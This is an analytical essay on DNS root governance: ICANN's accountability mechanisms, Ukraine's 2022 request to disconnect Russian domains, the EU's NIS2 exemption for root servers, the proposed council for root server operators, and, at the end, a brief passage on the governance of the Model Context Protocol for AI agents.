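Sophia Bekele thinks the safeguards provide procedures without results. Her company, DotConnectAfrica, applied for .africa and won an independent review in 2015, but another applicant got the domain. In CircleID's *ICANN Accountability Without gTLD Remedies Is Just Documentation*, she compares her company's case with the dispute over .web. A company backed by Verisign won .web at auction for $135 million, and Afilias later won a review over ICANN's handling of the domain. Afilias, by then called Altanovo, began a second case but withdrew it in July 2026 without having obtained .web.

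Bekele has an interest in the matter, and a finding that ICANN broke its rules does not mean that the complainant deserved the domain. A review can also change the outcome, as in the .xxx case, where the applicant won in 2010 and ICANN approved the domain the following year, although the panel's decision was not binding. But Bekele does identify a real weakness, which is that even a binding ruling may only declare that ICANN was wrong. In the second .web case, ICANN argued that the panel could not order the steps that would have given Altanovo the domain.

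The Empowered Community has a different weakness, in that its powers are better suited to an emergency than to slow neglect, where each postponement seems reasonable and none justifies a confrontation on its own. ALAC needed the support of only one other member to move its 2026 petition forward. The other members had about a week to respond, but their reasons suggest that more time would not have changed their minds. They judged that a fight with the Board would do more harm than another delay.

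NTIA had more leverage over ICANN while it was preparing to leave, because ICANN wanted the transition and NTIA could withhold it until ICANN accepted reforms that its Board had partly resisted. Once the contract expired, nobody outside ICANN's community could make a similar demand. Anyone handing over control of a shared AI service would face the same problem, and would benefit from seeing the safeguards used at least once before giving up the power to insist on them.

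In its petition, ALAC comes close to alleging industry capture. It accuses ICANN of concentrating on new top-level domains, which bring in money, at the expense of the reviews it owes the community. Almost all of ICANN's income comes from fees on domain names, and the companies that pay them have seats in the GNSO, so the industry has both a motive and a way to influence ICANN. But the address registries, which have little to gain from new domains, also declined to support ALAC. Fatigue and indifference therefore explain the failure of its petitions at least as well as capture does.

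## Government pressure on the root since 2016

Since NTIA's contract with ICANN expired, no government has had a formal role in changing the root zone, but several have tried to influence the root. Ukraine asked ICANN to punish Russia by disconnecting its domains. The European Union drafted a law that would have regulated the root server operators. India wants its own root server, and an American lawyer has argued that three existing servers are US national infrastructure. The institutions defended themselves differently against requests for punishment, attempts at regulation and claims of ownership.

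### Ukraine's request to disconnect Russia

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's deputy prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, asked ICANN's chief executive, Göran Marby, to revoke the domains .ru, .рф (its Cyrillic counterpart) and .su (a leftover from the Soviet Union), permanently or temporarily (Fedorov, 2022). He also asked ICANN to help revoke the certificates that browsers use to authenticate websites under those domains, and to shut down four root server machines, one in St Petersburg and three in Moscow. Fedorov blamed Russian propaganda sites for making the invasion possible. In a separate letter, Ukraine asked RIPE NCC to withdraw its Russian members' right to use their internet addresses.

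Marby refused on 2 March. Domain Incite's *ICANN says NO to Ukraine's Big Ask* quotes his reply that ICANN has "no sanction-levying authority". For country-code domains, ICANN mostly checks requests from authorised parties inside the country concerned. No policy lets it disconnect a domain on its own initiative, and Marby warned that doing so would permanently damage trust in the system.

ICANN had no mandate to remove .ru, but it could have told Verisign to delete its entry in the root zone. Resolvers would then have lost the domain within about two days.

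ICANN probably had the means to shut down the four machines too, because Fedorov listed them under 199.7.83.42, the address of L, ICANN's own root server. Marby replied that "independent operators" maintain the many nodes of the root server system, according to internetnews.me. That is true of the system as a whole, but his reply did not cover the machines on Fedorov's list.

The better defence here was that a shutdown would have achieved almost nothing. On a network operators' mailing list, an engineer who signed as drc estimated that even if every operator switched off its machines in Russia, lookups there would become only slightly slower. Russia had also practised running its networks cut off from the rest of the world, so it probably had substitutes ready.

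On 10 March, RIPE NCC (2022) rejected the request it had received to withdraw Russian addresses. It said it had no mandate to withdraw addresses and was bound by Dutch law and its community's policies. It also said that deleting the Russian entries from its register of who holds which addresses would be unlikely to stop Russian traffic soon, because each network decides for itself whose traffic to carry. The deletion would also make it harder for other networks to see where traffic came from and block it. RIPE NCC did promise its Ukrainian members that they would not lose their addresses if the war kept them from paying their bills.

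Internet Governance Project's *ICANN, Ukraine and Leveraging Internet Identifiers* (2022) also objected that the letter treated ICANN's chief executive and the head of IANA as if they could act alone. If they could, it argued, ICANN's elaborate policy process would be worthless, and the next request might concern copyright or censorship. The article added that Ukrainian networks could already block Russian ones, and that cutting Russians off from independent news would suit Putin.

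Hardly anyone defended the request as written, but some people thought it was refused too readily. Niels ten Oever, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, called RIPE NCC's claim to neutrality "underdeveloped (and frankly underwhelming)" in the mailing-list thread *RIPE NCC Executive Board Resolution on Provision of Critical Services* (2022). He then signed a statement with 34 others, including three members of the European Parliament, a serving ICANN director and ICANN's founding president. *Multistakeholder Imposition of Internet Sanctions* (Groothuis, Woodcock and colleagues, 2022) argued that the internet's institutions have a duty to consider sanctions in a humanitarian crisis rather than dismiss them outright.

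Groothuis and colleagues still rejected most of what Ukraine had asked for. They argued that removing .ru would mainly hurt Russian-speaking civilians, since military networks were unlikely to depend on foreign name servers. Russia would probably respond by setting up its own root, and other countries might follow. Instead, they proposed a small body that would publish lists of addresses and domains belonging to the Russian military and its propaganda agencies, once its members agreed on them by consensus. Any network could choose to block what was on the lists, using the same kind of data feed already used to block spam.

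A blocklist is a better answer than neutrality alone because it separates the decision to punish from control of the root. ICANN can only remove a whole top-level domain, which would affect every school and hospital that uses it, while a blocklist can target a single broadcaster and each network can choose to ignore it. The Internet Governance Project saw another possible route, which was to transfer .ru to a new manager on the grounds that the Russian state had misused it. That would probably have required new policy, and the managers of other country-code domains might have opposed a rule that could later threaten them.

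ICANN could refuse Ukraine by saying it had no mandate to act, because Ukraine had no legal power over it. That defence would be much weaker against the United States, where ICANN, PTI and Verisign are all based and a court or a sanctions law could compel them to act.

### The EU's draft rules for root servers

The European Union did have legal power over some of the operators. Netnod and RIPE NCC are based in the EU, and all twelve operators have equipment there. In late 2020 the European Commission proposed NIS2, a directive on the cybersecurity of essential services, and included root servers in its scope.

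In a 2022 webinar, Robert Carolina, general counsel of ISC, which runs the F server, explained that the draft applied to anyone who provided root service to people in the EU. Because a resolver in Paris may query any of the thirteen root servers, the draft as written would have covered all twelve operators, including NASA and the US Army. In *Governing the “Ungovernable”*, Carolina (2022) suggested that some Commission officials had not intended this, because the Commission's reports kept referring to the two operators based in the EU.

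Carolina's main objection was to the precedent. If 27 member states could each regulate the root servers, every other country could claim the same right. Operators would face conflicting standards and reporting duties, and might divide their operations along national borders to satisfy them. Carolina spoke in a personal capacity but worked for an operator that the draft would have regulated. The objection also had little to do with the rules themselves, which dealt with security and did not affect the contents of the root zone.

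The European Parliament accepted the argument. Bart Groothuis, who later signed the statement on sanctions, was steering the directive through the Parliament. In his May 2021 report, he recommended leaving root servers out, because regulating them could "encourage and empower" states that want governments to control the internet. The committee responsible agreed in October by 70 votes to 3. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, apparently wanted to put at least some of the operators back in, but Carolina doubted that anyone could find a principled way to choose which ones. The directive that the EU adopted in December 2022 exempts root name servers.

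The operators escaped regulation because enough legislators cared more about the precedent they would set for other governments than about supervising the root. The EU had the authority to legislate and could have enforced its rules against at least Netnod and RIPE NCC. A law limited to those two would have answered the objection to regulating operators abroad, though it would still have set a precedent. Because the decision was political, a later Parliament could decide differently.

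The exemption also had a drawback, because it left operators to make their own arrangements for reporting incidents. At ICANN's meeting of government delegates and RSSAC in March 2026, the Dutch delegate, Marco Hogewoning, noted that many of RSSAC's recommendations on incident reporting depended on a governing body that did not yet exist. He asked whether the operators could start without it, and the American delegate also wanted an update on the work. Osborn answered that a brief outage at the root matters very little because the data changes so slowly. That is a fair point about users, but the C server's fault in 2024 showed that engineers planning changes to the root zone also need prompt reports.

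### The American government's root servers

The operators and ICANN had meanwhile been working on their own governing body, which led to a dispute over the three servers that US agencies run: E (NASA), G (the Defense Information Systems Agency) and H (the Army Research Laboratory). In February 2026 a working group proposed a council that could eventually appoint and remove operators.

Michael Palage, an intellectual property lawyer who has taken part in ICANN for over 25 years, thought this could destroy ICANN. In *ICANN's Ultimate Demise?*, published on CircleID just before ICANN's March meeting in Mumbai, he called the three servers "critical national infrastructure" of the United States. He expected the Trump administration to react badly if a committee under a California non-profit could take a root server away from the military. He thought the president might issue an executive order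 to reclaim the IANA functions if ICANN's Board went ahead. He also doubted that the administration would accept a ban on publishing an altered root zone if it were fighting a foreign government.

Milton Mueller replied in the comments that it was "absurd" to call a root server American infrastructure, because the root is supposed to serve the whole world neutrally. He described the three servers as "legacy arrangements" and asked what was wrong with considering whether to reduce the US share by one or two. He added that the military's servers were known to be among the worst performers.

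Palage overstated how close the danger was. According to ICANN's *Presenting the Functional Model for Root Server System Governance* (2026), the working group's chair, Brad Verd, told the Mumbai meeting that the Board would not act on the report during or immediately after it. The report contains no procedure for removing an operator, and the council would have no authority until the third phase, after two preparatory ones. All twelve operators, including the three US agencies, had seats in the working group, which approved the report by consensus according to Verd (2026), in *Root Server System Governance Working Group (GWG) Deliverables*. But engineers from NASA and the Army do not speak for the White House, and Palage was right about where the plan led, since Verd expected operators to sign contracts in the end, with removal as a possible result of a breach.

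Mueller's reply combines two arguments that don't fit together well. If nationality should not matter at the root, any operator could legitimately be removed for poor performance, but none because of the size of the American share. The group representing ICANN's registrars had already asked for something close to this in its comments on the draft. It wanted a strictly technical process for adding and removing operators, with a right of appeal, and funding rules that gave no single government outsized influence (RrSG, 2025).

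The three servers, E, G and H, also matter less to American power than either side implied. The agencies that run them cannot sign an altered root zone, and the United States has far more leverage through ICANN, Verisign and the two key ceremony sites. It would keep that leverage if it lost the three servers, and could use it by issuing an executive order aimed at the IANA functions.

Nobody has yet had to defend the plan against the US government. Two days before Verd's presentation, the American delegate, Susan Chalmers, told the meeting with RSSAC that her government had commented on the proposal and was "closely following" the discussions to make sure the system stayed stable and secure, but she made no threat. ICANN would also struggle to expel an agency that refused to leave. Karl Auerbach, commenting on Palage's article, could not see what ICANN could do except withhold the root zone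 file, which anyone can download.

### Root servers for India and other states

Mueller also worried that Palage's language would encourage governments that want a root server for the same reason. He named China, India and Russia, which he said were not satisfied with anycast copies of other organisations' servers.

India has been asking for its own root server for years. *India at the Internet's Root* (Kovacs and Handa, 2016) reports that the government mainly wanted a greater commitment from ICANN and influence more in proportion to India's share of internet users. It also hoped for technical training and investment. More recently, the government has stressed security. On 19 June 2026, S. Krishnan, the senior official for information technology, repeated the request, citing India's large online population and the need for a more resilient network, according to The Pioneer's *Why India wants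 its own internet root server from ICANN*.

India already has about 60 root server machines, the first of which arrived in August 2005, as Amitabh Singhal noted in a comment correcting the article. These copies answer Indian users faster, save international bandwidth and can keep working if an undersea cable breaks. The Pioneer reports that India now wants copies of all thirteen servers on its soil, which would be a modest improvement. Sushil Pal, India's delegate in Mumbai, went further and asked whether RSSAC would advise ICANN to diversify the root servers themselves.

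A government could get three different things when it asks for a root server "of its own".

| What the country would gain | A foreign operator's copy | A domestic operator | Copies of the root zone in its own resolvers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster answers at home | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Answers during a short break in foreign connections | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protection if a foreign operator withdraws its machines | No | Yes | Yes |
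| A vote in RSSAC | No | Yes | No |
| Power to change what the root contains | No | No | No |

None of these options would protect a country that was cut off for long. Every copy has to be refreshed from abroad, and under the root zone's settings, a server should stop using its copy after seven days without an update. Osborn also pointed out that someone who can't reach the root servers usually can't reach much else either.

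Ukraine asked for root server machines to be withdrawn from Russia, which gives some support to the fear that a foreign operator might withdraw its machines from a country. But the likely effect was tiny, and a country that is still worried can have its internet providers load the root zone into their resolvers without anyone's permission. The vote in RSSAC is the only item in the table that requires a domestic operator. This fits the reasons India gave in 2016 better than those it gives now.

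Resolvers that check signatures will reject changes a national operator makes to the root zone, but a determined government could create a separate root by ordering its internet providers to trust a different key.

So far, the obstacle for governments that want their own operator has been practical rather than principled, because nobody has had the power to appoint one since Postel died. When the journalist Monika Ermert asked whether other regions would ask for an operator, Verd said the new model had no procedure for adding one either. Another participant asked whether India would have a reserved seat on the council, and Peter Koch of DENIC, the German registry, answered that no country would.

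That protects the root from governments, but it also protects the twelve current operators, which either ran a root server before ICANN existed or took one over from an organisation that did. Netnod, one of the twelve, sees growing demands from states and large companies as a threat, and argues that these states and companies need visible accountability to reassure them, even if they have no seat on the council. Osborn told Pal that the engineers had stopped adding operators because anycast made more of them unnecessary, and that this was politically "nuts". He did not know how the problem would be solved, but agreed that it had to be.

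## The attempt to make root server operators accountable, 2015 to 2026

Work on a way to add and remove operators began in 2015. Much of the debate about ending American stewardship concerned how ICANN would be accountable to its community, and RSSAC began to ask the same about the root server operators. ICANN's slide deck *The Root Server System Governance Structure* (2026) lists three questions from that time: who holds the operators accountable and for what, how the operators make sure that the service continues, and who the stakeholders are.

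The answer to the first question was nobody. The operators governed themselves by working closely together, and RSSAC could not give them orders. As late as August 2026, RSSAC (2026) wrote in its rules of procedure that it had "no formal authority" and depended on others to follow its advice. Milton Mueller recalled in a comment on CircleID that the US government and ICANN had planned to reform the arrangement in about 1999 but took twenty years to get around to it.

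### From RSSAC037 to a working group

In June 2018, RSSAC proposed a governance model in a document known as RSSAC037. RSSAC037 named the stakeholders and divided the work of governing the system into separate functions. In a companion document, RSSAC038, RSSAC asked ICANN's Board to start a community process to finish the model, estimate its cost, and implement it.

One function would decide whether the system needed more or fewer operators, and another would decide which organisations to appoint or remove. The Internet Governance Project praised this separation, which makes it harder to remove a particular operator on the pretext that the system has too many. The Project also wanted operators in more countries because it considered heavy reliance on a single jurisdiction a risk, but it did not want governments to choose them or countries to have a right to one.

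The Board took about 18 months to work out how to respond. Brad Verd, who later chaired the working group, told the Mumbai meeting that ICANN's usual procedures did not fit, because the operators were not part of ICANN and the IAB also had to be involved. The Board eventually set up a group with seats for all twelve operators, the generic and country-code registries, SSAC and the IETF.

Meanwhile the operators set out what they would accept in 65 criteria for judging any governance proposal, which RSSAC adopted in 2021 as RSSAC058. Fifty-two of the criteria concern the substance of a proposal, five the transition to it, and eight how it should describe its functions. The operators know the system best, so their criteria were bound to be useful, but drafting them also let the operators set much of the standard for the body that would later evaluate them.

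The group started over in 2022. Verd counted 59 teleconferences, ten ICANN meetings and four workshops between then and the final report. The group spent most of its time on principles and agreed on 52: 20 on the balance of powers, 17 on appointing and removing operators, and 15 on money.

Huston, one of the IETF's two liaisons to the group, blames its membership for the result. The first version of the group had considered a wider range of models. Then the operators asked that each of them take part directly, and in his view the group could then do little more than restate existing arrangements. Peter Koch, who represented country-code registries, was more forgiving. He told a meeting in Seville in June 2026 that the group could not have reached any solution without giving every operator a seat on the new council.

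*Root Server System Supporting Organization*, an undated ICANN outline, describes another design, a body inside ICANN that would replace RSSAC and join the Empowered Community. Its council would include registries, security experts and members of a broad technical caucus, but the outline does not reserve a seat for each operator. The council could call on a panel to review an operator. Joining the Empowered Community would have given the root server system a vote on ICANN's own accountability, but the design would have brought the operators much further into ICANN than they had ever been.

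### The proposed council

The working group approved its final report by consensus on 18 February 2026. The report, which has the same title as the slides, proposes a council with 24 voting members. Each of the twelve operators has one vote, the generic registries have six between them, and the country-code registries have another six. The IETF, IANA and the Root Zone Maintainer each send a liaison. RIPE NCC's *ICANN consultation functional model for root server system governance*, a notice about the 2025 draft, specifies that liaisons do not vote.

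With the help of a secretariat, the council would be responsible for five functions:

- strategy, architecture and policy, which includes the rules on accountability;
- the designation and removal of operators;
- performance monitoring and evaluation;
- security incident reporting, which regulators and governments had asked for;
- finance and resource management.

The council may hand these functions to committees or carry them out itself, as Koch explained in ICANN's *ccNSO Joint Session with GNSO RySG* (2026), the transcript of the Seville meeting. The separation that the Internet Governance Project liked in 2018 would therefore last only if the council chose to keep it.

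Registries got seats because they depend directly on the root servers, without which their domains would disappear from the internet, and because they already have organisations that can appoint representatives. Companies and networks that run resolvers depend on the root servers just as directly, but the working group found no organisation that could speak for them. Verd said they could join later if they formed one. When Abdulkarim Oloyede, a participant in Mumbai, asked about end users, Verd said they could comment during public comment periods and could also apply for seats as a well-organised group.

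The council would gain authority over the operators only in the last of three phases. In the initiation phase, volunteers would form the council and secretariat and draft a charter and basic procedures. In the establishment phase, they would write the detailed rules, including those on money and membership. The third phase, governance, would begin once the participants agreed that they had reached certain milestones. ICANN would host the council for the first two phases, and the participants would then decide whether to keep it there.

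### What the operators could pass or block

The operators have exactly half of the 24 votes, so their power depends on how large a majority a decision needs. A motion fails if so many members oppose it that the remaining votes fall short of the required number. The table shows the effect of three common thresholds if everyone votes.

| Majority required | Votes to pass | Registry votes the operators need | Votes that can block |
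|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 13 | 1 | 12 |
| Two thirds | 16 | 4 | 9 |
| Three quarters | 18 | 6 | 7 |

Under a simple majority, the twelve operators could block any decision and pass any decision with the support of one registry. The registries would have the same power, needing only one operator's support to pass a decision. A higher threshold would make it harder for the operators to impose a decision, but it would also make them harder to remove. If removal took a two-thirds vote, nine operators could block a colleague's removal even if all twelve registry members and the other three operators voted for it.

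The rules on who may vote could matter as much as the threshold. If an operator may not vote on its own removal, 23 votes remain and 12 make a majority, so the registries could remove it without the support of any other operator. The operators would have good reason to resist either that rule or a simple-majority threshold.

Verisign's double role could, however, give the operators a majority. It runs two root servers and the registry for .com, so one of its employees could sit on the council for the operators and another for the generic registries. If the second employee voted with the operators, the operators would have 13 votes, a simple majority, without help from any other registry. This is quite plausible, since Verisign employees already hold similar positions. Verd represents the company in RSSAC, and Samantha Demetriou, who presented the plan to the registries in Seville with Koch,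 represents the generic registries on the GNSO's council. Verisign would also send the non-voting liaison for the Root Zone Maintainer.

A new operator could also give the operators a majority on their own. If India's request succeeded and the thirteenth operator got a seat, they would have 13 of 25 votes. Verd said the council could adjust its seats if the number of operators changed, and Koch admitted that "the mathematics could be interesting". He pointed out that twelve is a convenient number because three outside groups could have four seats each, or four groups could have three. But under this division, every new group would take seats from the registries and leave the operators with half.

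The operators would not always vote together. A Swedish exchange operator, an American network provider and NASA have little in common besides their root servers, and they already disagree about how urgently they need money. They are most likely to agree on how easy it should be for the council to remove one of them, and they may also agree on when the governance phase should begin. If that decision needed a simple majority, the operators could indefinitely delay the council's authority over them.

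### How an operator could leave or lose its place

The report leaves the removal procedure to the council, but Verd's account of the phases shows roughly how it would come about. Suppose an operator repeatedly served out-of-date copies of the root zone. Before the council could remove it, the following would have to happen:

1. ICANN's Board accepts the model, and the operators and registries agree to take part.
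2. The council writes performance standards and a procedure for removal.
3. The operators sign contracts that include service levels, and the council enters the governance phase.
4. Monitoring shows that the operator has breached its contract, and the council votes to remove it.
5. ICANN and Verisign delete its entry from the root zone.

An operator could avoid all this by refusing to sign. In Mumbai, the journalist Monika Ermert asked what would happen if some operators did not agree to take part, or whether they would eventually have to. Verd replied that the working group had not addressed this and that the Board would have to consider it when it wrote a charter. According to ICANN's transcript, he said that agreeing at the start means only that an operator is willing to participate.

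This helps explain why the plan gives the operators half of the votes. Nobody can force NASA or RIPE NCC to sign a contract, and a council that most operators ignored would be useless. The plan therefore offers operators votes in return for accepting obligations later. But they would receive the votes in the initiation phase and accept the obligations only when the governance phase began, so the registries would have little leverage in between.

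The plan would still help an operator that wanted to leave. Liman complained that he could not quit, and the plan would allow operators to resign. It would also let the council choose a replacement, a power nobody has had since Postel died.

### Measuring an operator's performance

The council can hold an operator to a performance standard only if someone measures the operator's performance. RSSAC described how to measure it in RSSAC047, published in 2020. Machines in different parts of the world query each root server and record whether it answers, how quickly, whether the answer is correct, and how soon the server has each new version of the root zone.

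The faults at C and L show why a council would have to interpret test results. A test of availability alone would have missed C's outdated copy of the root zone, because C was still answering every query. During L's fault, a machine on Deutsche Telekom's network would have recorded a complete failure over IPv4, while one elsewhere might have recorded nothing unusual. Since an upstream provider had caused that fault, the council would also have to decide whether to count it against ICANN, which runs L.

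ICANN's technology office ran a pilot of these measurements. According to the minutes in RSSAC (2026), the office's representative told RSSAC on 9 June 2026 that it was shutting the pilot down because the pilot cost too much, few people had asked for the data, and a presentation in Mumbai had drawn little interest. One of the engineers responsible for RSSAC047 asked whether ICANN had considered paying a professional contractor to run the measurements permanently, but ICANN had neither the budget nor enough evidence of demand. RSSAC asked three of its participants to collect opinions before its July meeting. Nobody from Cogent or NASA is on the attendance list for the June meeting.

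The next day, Demetriou asked registries at the Seville meeting which problem the new council should solve first. The most popular of the six answers was the criteria for adding or removing an operator. Irina Danelia, a participant, had voted for evaluating performance, reasoning that the measurements would show whether any operator needed to be added or removed. She was right to put evaluation first, because without agreed measurements the council would have to rely on reputation, and an operator facing removal could reasonably call the decision political.

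Other measurements exist, but the operators produce most of them. They publish statistics on their own traffic under another voluntary RSSAC standard. RIPE NCC, which runs K, also runs the network of devices behind DNSMON and RootViz. ICANN's pilot had the same problem, since ICANN runs L. These measurements may be accurate, and anyone can check some of them by querying the servers. But a registry that wanted to remove an operator would probably need data from an organization that doesn't run a root server.

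### Who would pay

Under the plan, both the council and the root servers might need funding. ICANN would pay most of the cost of the new structure in the first two phases. Nobody has settled who would pay for it after that, or whether the operators would be paid for their service. Verd said the report lists funding as a risk, and that the Board's chair, Tripti Sinha, had told the group that ICANN would work out where the money would come from.

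The ccNSO Council, which represents country-code registries within ICANN, asked for more detail on finance. It also doubted that registries could keep supplying enough volunteers, and suggested a smaller council or weighted voting instead. Huston called the report's treatment of money cursory. The report did not explain where the secretariat would be incorporated, how much it would cost or who would fund it.

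Paying the operators would make them easier to hold to account, because a funder could respond to a fault like Cogent's by withholding money, which would be more proportionate than removing the operator. But it would also give the funder influence over organisations whose financial independence is meant to prevent capture. ICANN would be an awkward funder because it controls the contents of the root zone and runs a root server itself.

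Some operators would need the money more than others. It could make a great difference to ISC and very little to the three American agencies. Netnod describes itself in its comments on the draft as a for-profit company owned by a non-profit foundation (Netnod, 2025), and it already has other income.

Huston doubts that donated service is healthy. In most markets, growing demand brings in revenue that pays for growth and attracts new suppliers, but at the root it only means larger donations from the same twelve organisations. He compares this to "dumping", or selling far below cost to drive out competitors. The comparison is weak because newcomers could not enter even if the operators charged, since nobody can appoint them. But he is right that an operator has no financial reason to improve its service.

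### Support and objections in 2025

ICANN invited comments on a draft of the plan from August to September 2025. SSAC supported the draft. Its *SAC131* (2025) praised the operators for their independence, global coverage and "exemplary" record of uptime. The operators earned that record without a council, so the record is a better argument for keeping their independence than for the new structure.

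The Internet Architecture Board (IAB, 2025) wanted strong governance of the root servers but thought the draft too vague on accountability, practical operations and timely decisions. It feared that some recommendations might be impossible to carry out, and concluded that the draft did not adequately follow RSSAC's 2018 advice. If ICANN's Board accepted the plan, the IAB wanted more detail and a new round of comments at each phase.

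Netnod was also dissatisfied, although it would get a vote. Lindeberg (2025), writing for the company, argued that the structure would last only if people accepted it in a wider global context. The regional address registries felt left out. In the comments collected by ICANN (2025), they called their joint organisation an "essential stakeholder" because it supplies data for finding the name that belongs to an address. Several others wanted to know how the council would relate to ICANN, according to *Rec 3*, ICANN's register for tracking RSSAC's advice.

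The final report did not settle that relationship because the working group, after long discussion, could not agree on it. In Seville, Koch mentioned three possibilities: an ICANN-controlled company like PTI, a body within ICANN's structure, or something entirely outside ICANN. ICANN would have the most control over a company like PTI. An outside body would better protect the operators from pressure on ICANN, but someone would have to create and fund it from scratch.

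Verd replied that the critics were asking for something outside the group's task. The Board had asked the group to design a model, and most of the concerns were about how to implement one. Verd described the group's instructions fairly, but critics could not judge whether the model would make anyone accountable without knowing who could remove an operator, on what grounds and by what majority. Huston thought the group had pushed the hardest questions "down the road" to a future body in which the operators would have half the votes.

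### The IAB's six demands

On 15 October 2026 the IAB wrote to ICANN's Board again, and this time it opposed the plan as it stood. Domain Brief's *Das IAB stellt sich gegen das geplante Aufsichtsmodell für die Root-Server* reports its central charge, which is that the model cannot hold the operators to account but offers them permanent funding and a virtually guaranteed future. The IAB asked for six changes before anyone sets up a council:

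1. More groups should join the council, for example ALAC, the IETF and IAB, the Governmental Advisory Committee and the regional address registries.
2. The operators, the registries and the other groups should have equal voting weight.
3. An organisation that runs both a root server and a top-level domain should not vote twice.
4. An independent panel should hear appeals against the appointment, removal or suspension of an operator.
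5. The community should have the same kind of control over the council as it has over ICANN's Board.
6. There should be a binding agreement on funding before the council exists.

The IAB also complained that the working group had deferred many of the 2025 objections to later phases. It warned that people might question the legitimacy of multistakeholder governance at the root if the Board followed the plan unchanged.

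Giving the three groups equal weight would change the arithmetic most. If each group had twelve votes, a simple majority would be 19 of 36. The operators would need seven allies to pass a motion instead of one, and six to block it instead of none. If a decision needed two thirds, the other two groups would have exactly the 24 votes required to pass it over the opposition of all twelve operators. That is much closer to what most people mean by accountability, but it also gives the operators more reason to refuse to join.

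The rule against double voting is easier to defend, because it removes an obvious conflict of interest and the operators would give up very little. An appeals panel would also help the operators, because it would give a university or a small non-profit some protection against a hostile majority, and outsiders would have more confidence in a removal upheld on appeal.

The request that the council be subject to oversight like that of ICANN's Board is less convincing. In 2025 and 2026, the Empowered Community's powers over the Board did not get the overdue accountability review started. Similar powers over the council might stop a flagrant abuse, but they would do little about an operator that performed poorly for years or a council that never wrote its removal procedure.

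The IAB's charge about money goes further than Verd's and Demetriou's descriptions of the plan, which both treated funding as unsettled. Demetriou said only that the operators might receive some. The charge makes more sense as a warning that ICANN would first pay for a structure that gave the operators formal recognition and half the votes, and that the operators could then delay the rules meant to bind them. The IAB's demand for binding funding in advance does not fully solve this, because a promise of money without a matching promise of performance would strengthen the operators' position further.

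The IAB also has an interest in the outcome, because it asked for voting seats for itself and the IETF, whose liaison would otherwise have no vote. But its objection is a problem for the plan's supporters, because it shows that consensus in the working group did not mean that the organisations behind its members were satisfied. The IETF had taken part in the group through people the IAB appointed.

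### Whether formal power invites politics

Some of the root's history supports leaving the operators alone. Karl Auerbach, commenting on Michael Palage's article, thought anycast was perhaps the most important single step in making the root reliable, and recalled that the operators had adopted it without telling ICANN or asking its consent. A council with a strategy function might have wanted a consultation first. Mueller agreed with Auerbach and saw the episode as evidence of the benefits of self-governance.

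Formal power also gives outsiders something to fight over. The operators' lack of formal governance had at least spared them such fights. Palage warned of retaliation from Washington over the proposed council's power to remove American agencies, a power nobody had held before. If the IAB got its way and governments gained votes, India could argue for an operator of its own in the same body where the United States defended its three.

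But the EU, Ukraine and India had made political demands about the root servers even though there was no council. Without a procedure, nobody had the authority to grant these demands or to refuse them on agreed grounds. Mueller wanted the root server function to stay technical, but he still preferred that ICANN's community settle the question through an institution. He thought the alternative was a contest between governments like those at the United Nations' internet conferences.

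The stronger objection is that the plan may create a council formal enough to attract political pressure but without enough authority to correct an operator. During the first two phases, which have no fixed end, governments and companies could lobby the council, but it could not yet measure, pay, discipline or replace anyone.

### What the Board has done

The Board has not committed itself. Three days after receiving the report, Sinha (2026) thanked Verd in *Root Server System Governance Working Group Final Report and Deliverables* and looked forward to "the path ahead". In June Demetriou told the registries that they did not have to do anything until the Board decided. CircleID's *ICANN Board to Review New gTLD Round Milestones, Root Server Governance* reported on 13 October that directors would continue examining the model at a workshop in Bali. Staff were to present preliminary work on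 implementation, a timeline and possible safeguards, but the agenda did not guarantee a decision. The Board was still deliberating when Domain Brief reported on the IAB's letter, which ICANN published on 21 October.

Eleven years after RSSAC asked its questions, the operators' obligations are still voluntary. One reason for the delay is probably that it has done users no visible harm. Nobody has had to replace an operator in an emergency, and each year without such an emergency makes the problem look less urgent.

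### Depending less on the operators

Huston would rather make the operators less important than build an institution to supervise them. Resolvers can already keep a complete copy of the root zone, as Google's public resolver does, and he proposes making this the default for every resolver. Content distribution networks, which already deliver web pages and videos from nearby machines, could deliver the root zone too with very little added traffic. The zone's signed checksum and serial number would let each resolver confirm that its copy was genuine and current.

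It would then hardly matter who ran the thirteen servers or how well. There would be less need to pay the operators, measure them or agree on how to remove them, and a government could ensure that its country had millions of copies without winning a seat anywhere. Mueller also mentioned local copies as a fallback if reform through ICANN failed. Resolvers can adopt them one at a time, without the agreement between operators that the council needs.

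It would take a long time to reach everyone, though. Old resolvers stay in service for years, as the trouble with expired trust anchors showed in October 2026, and they would keep querying the root servers. The operators would have to continue running the service for fewer and fewer users, with even less reason to spend money on it.

Local copies would also do nothing to restrain ICANN and Verisign. Today the operators could refuse to publish a root zone they considered illegitimate, if nearly all of them agreed. If resolvers fetched the file automatically from a distribution network, each resolver's owner would have to notice the problem and act alone. Huston's proposal would reduce the need to supervise the twelve publishers, but it would make it more important to supervise the two organisations that write and sign the file.

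## The Model Context Protocol and registries for AI agents

AI agents have a widely used common protocol but no common directory. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) sets the format in which an agent calls a tool, and a handful of people at a few companies control it. Registries that identify each agent and who is responsible for it would be more like a DNS root than MCP is, but several groups are still competing to build them.

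### One tool call

Suppose a customer asks an AI assistant for the status of a complaint they sent to an online shop. The shop runs an MCP server, a small program that offers tools to agents. The assistant's software connects to the server and requests a list of its tools. Each entry has the tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs it needs. The language model reads the list, picks a tool called getTicketStatus and supplies the complaint's number. The software sends this request in MCP's format, the server looks up the complaint, and the model uses the result to answer the customer.

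Without a shared format, every assistant would need its own code for every tool, so ten assistants and a hundred tools could need a thousand separate connections. With MCP, each of the 110 programs only has to support the protocol once.

### From one company to a foundation

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released MCP as open-source software in November 2024. Its competitor OpenAI began supporting it in March 2025. On 9 December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025), a new fund within the non-profit Linux Foundation, which hosts many large open-source projects. OpenAI and the payments company Block also contributed projects to the fund. API Evangelist's *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), a repost of the project's announcement, reports that MCP then had 10,000 active servers and 97 million monthly downloads of its developer kits. In August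 2026 the fund took in Agent2Agent, a protocol from Google that lets agents delegate tasks to one another.

### Who makes the decisions

*From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) uses charters, membership rules and public governance documents to work out who controls MCP. Anyone can contribute to the protocol, and regular contributors can rise to become maintainers. Six core maintainers decide its technical direction. Two lead maintainers above them hold "ultimate authority" for life.

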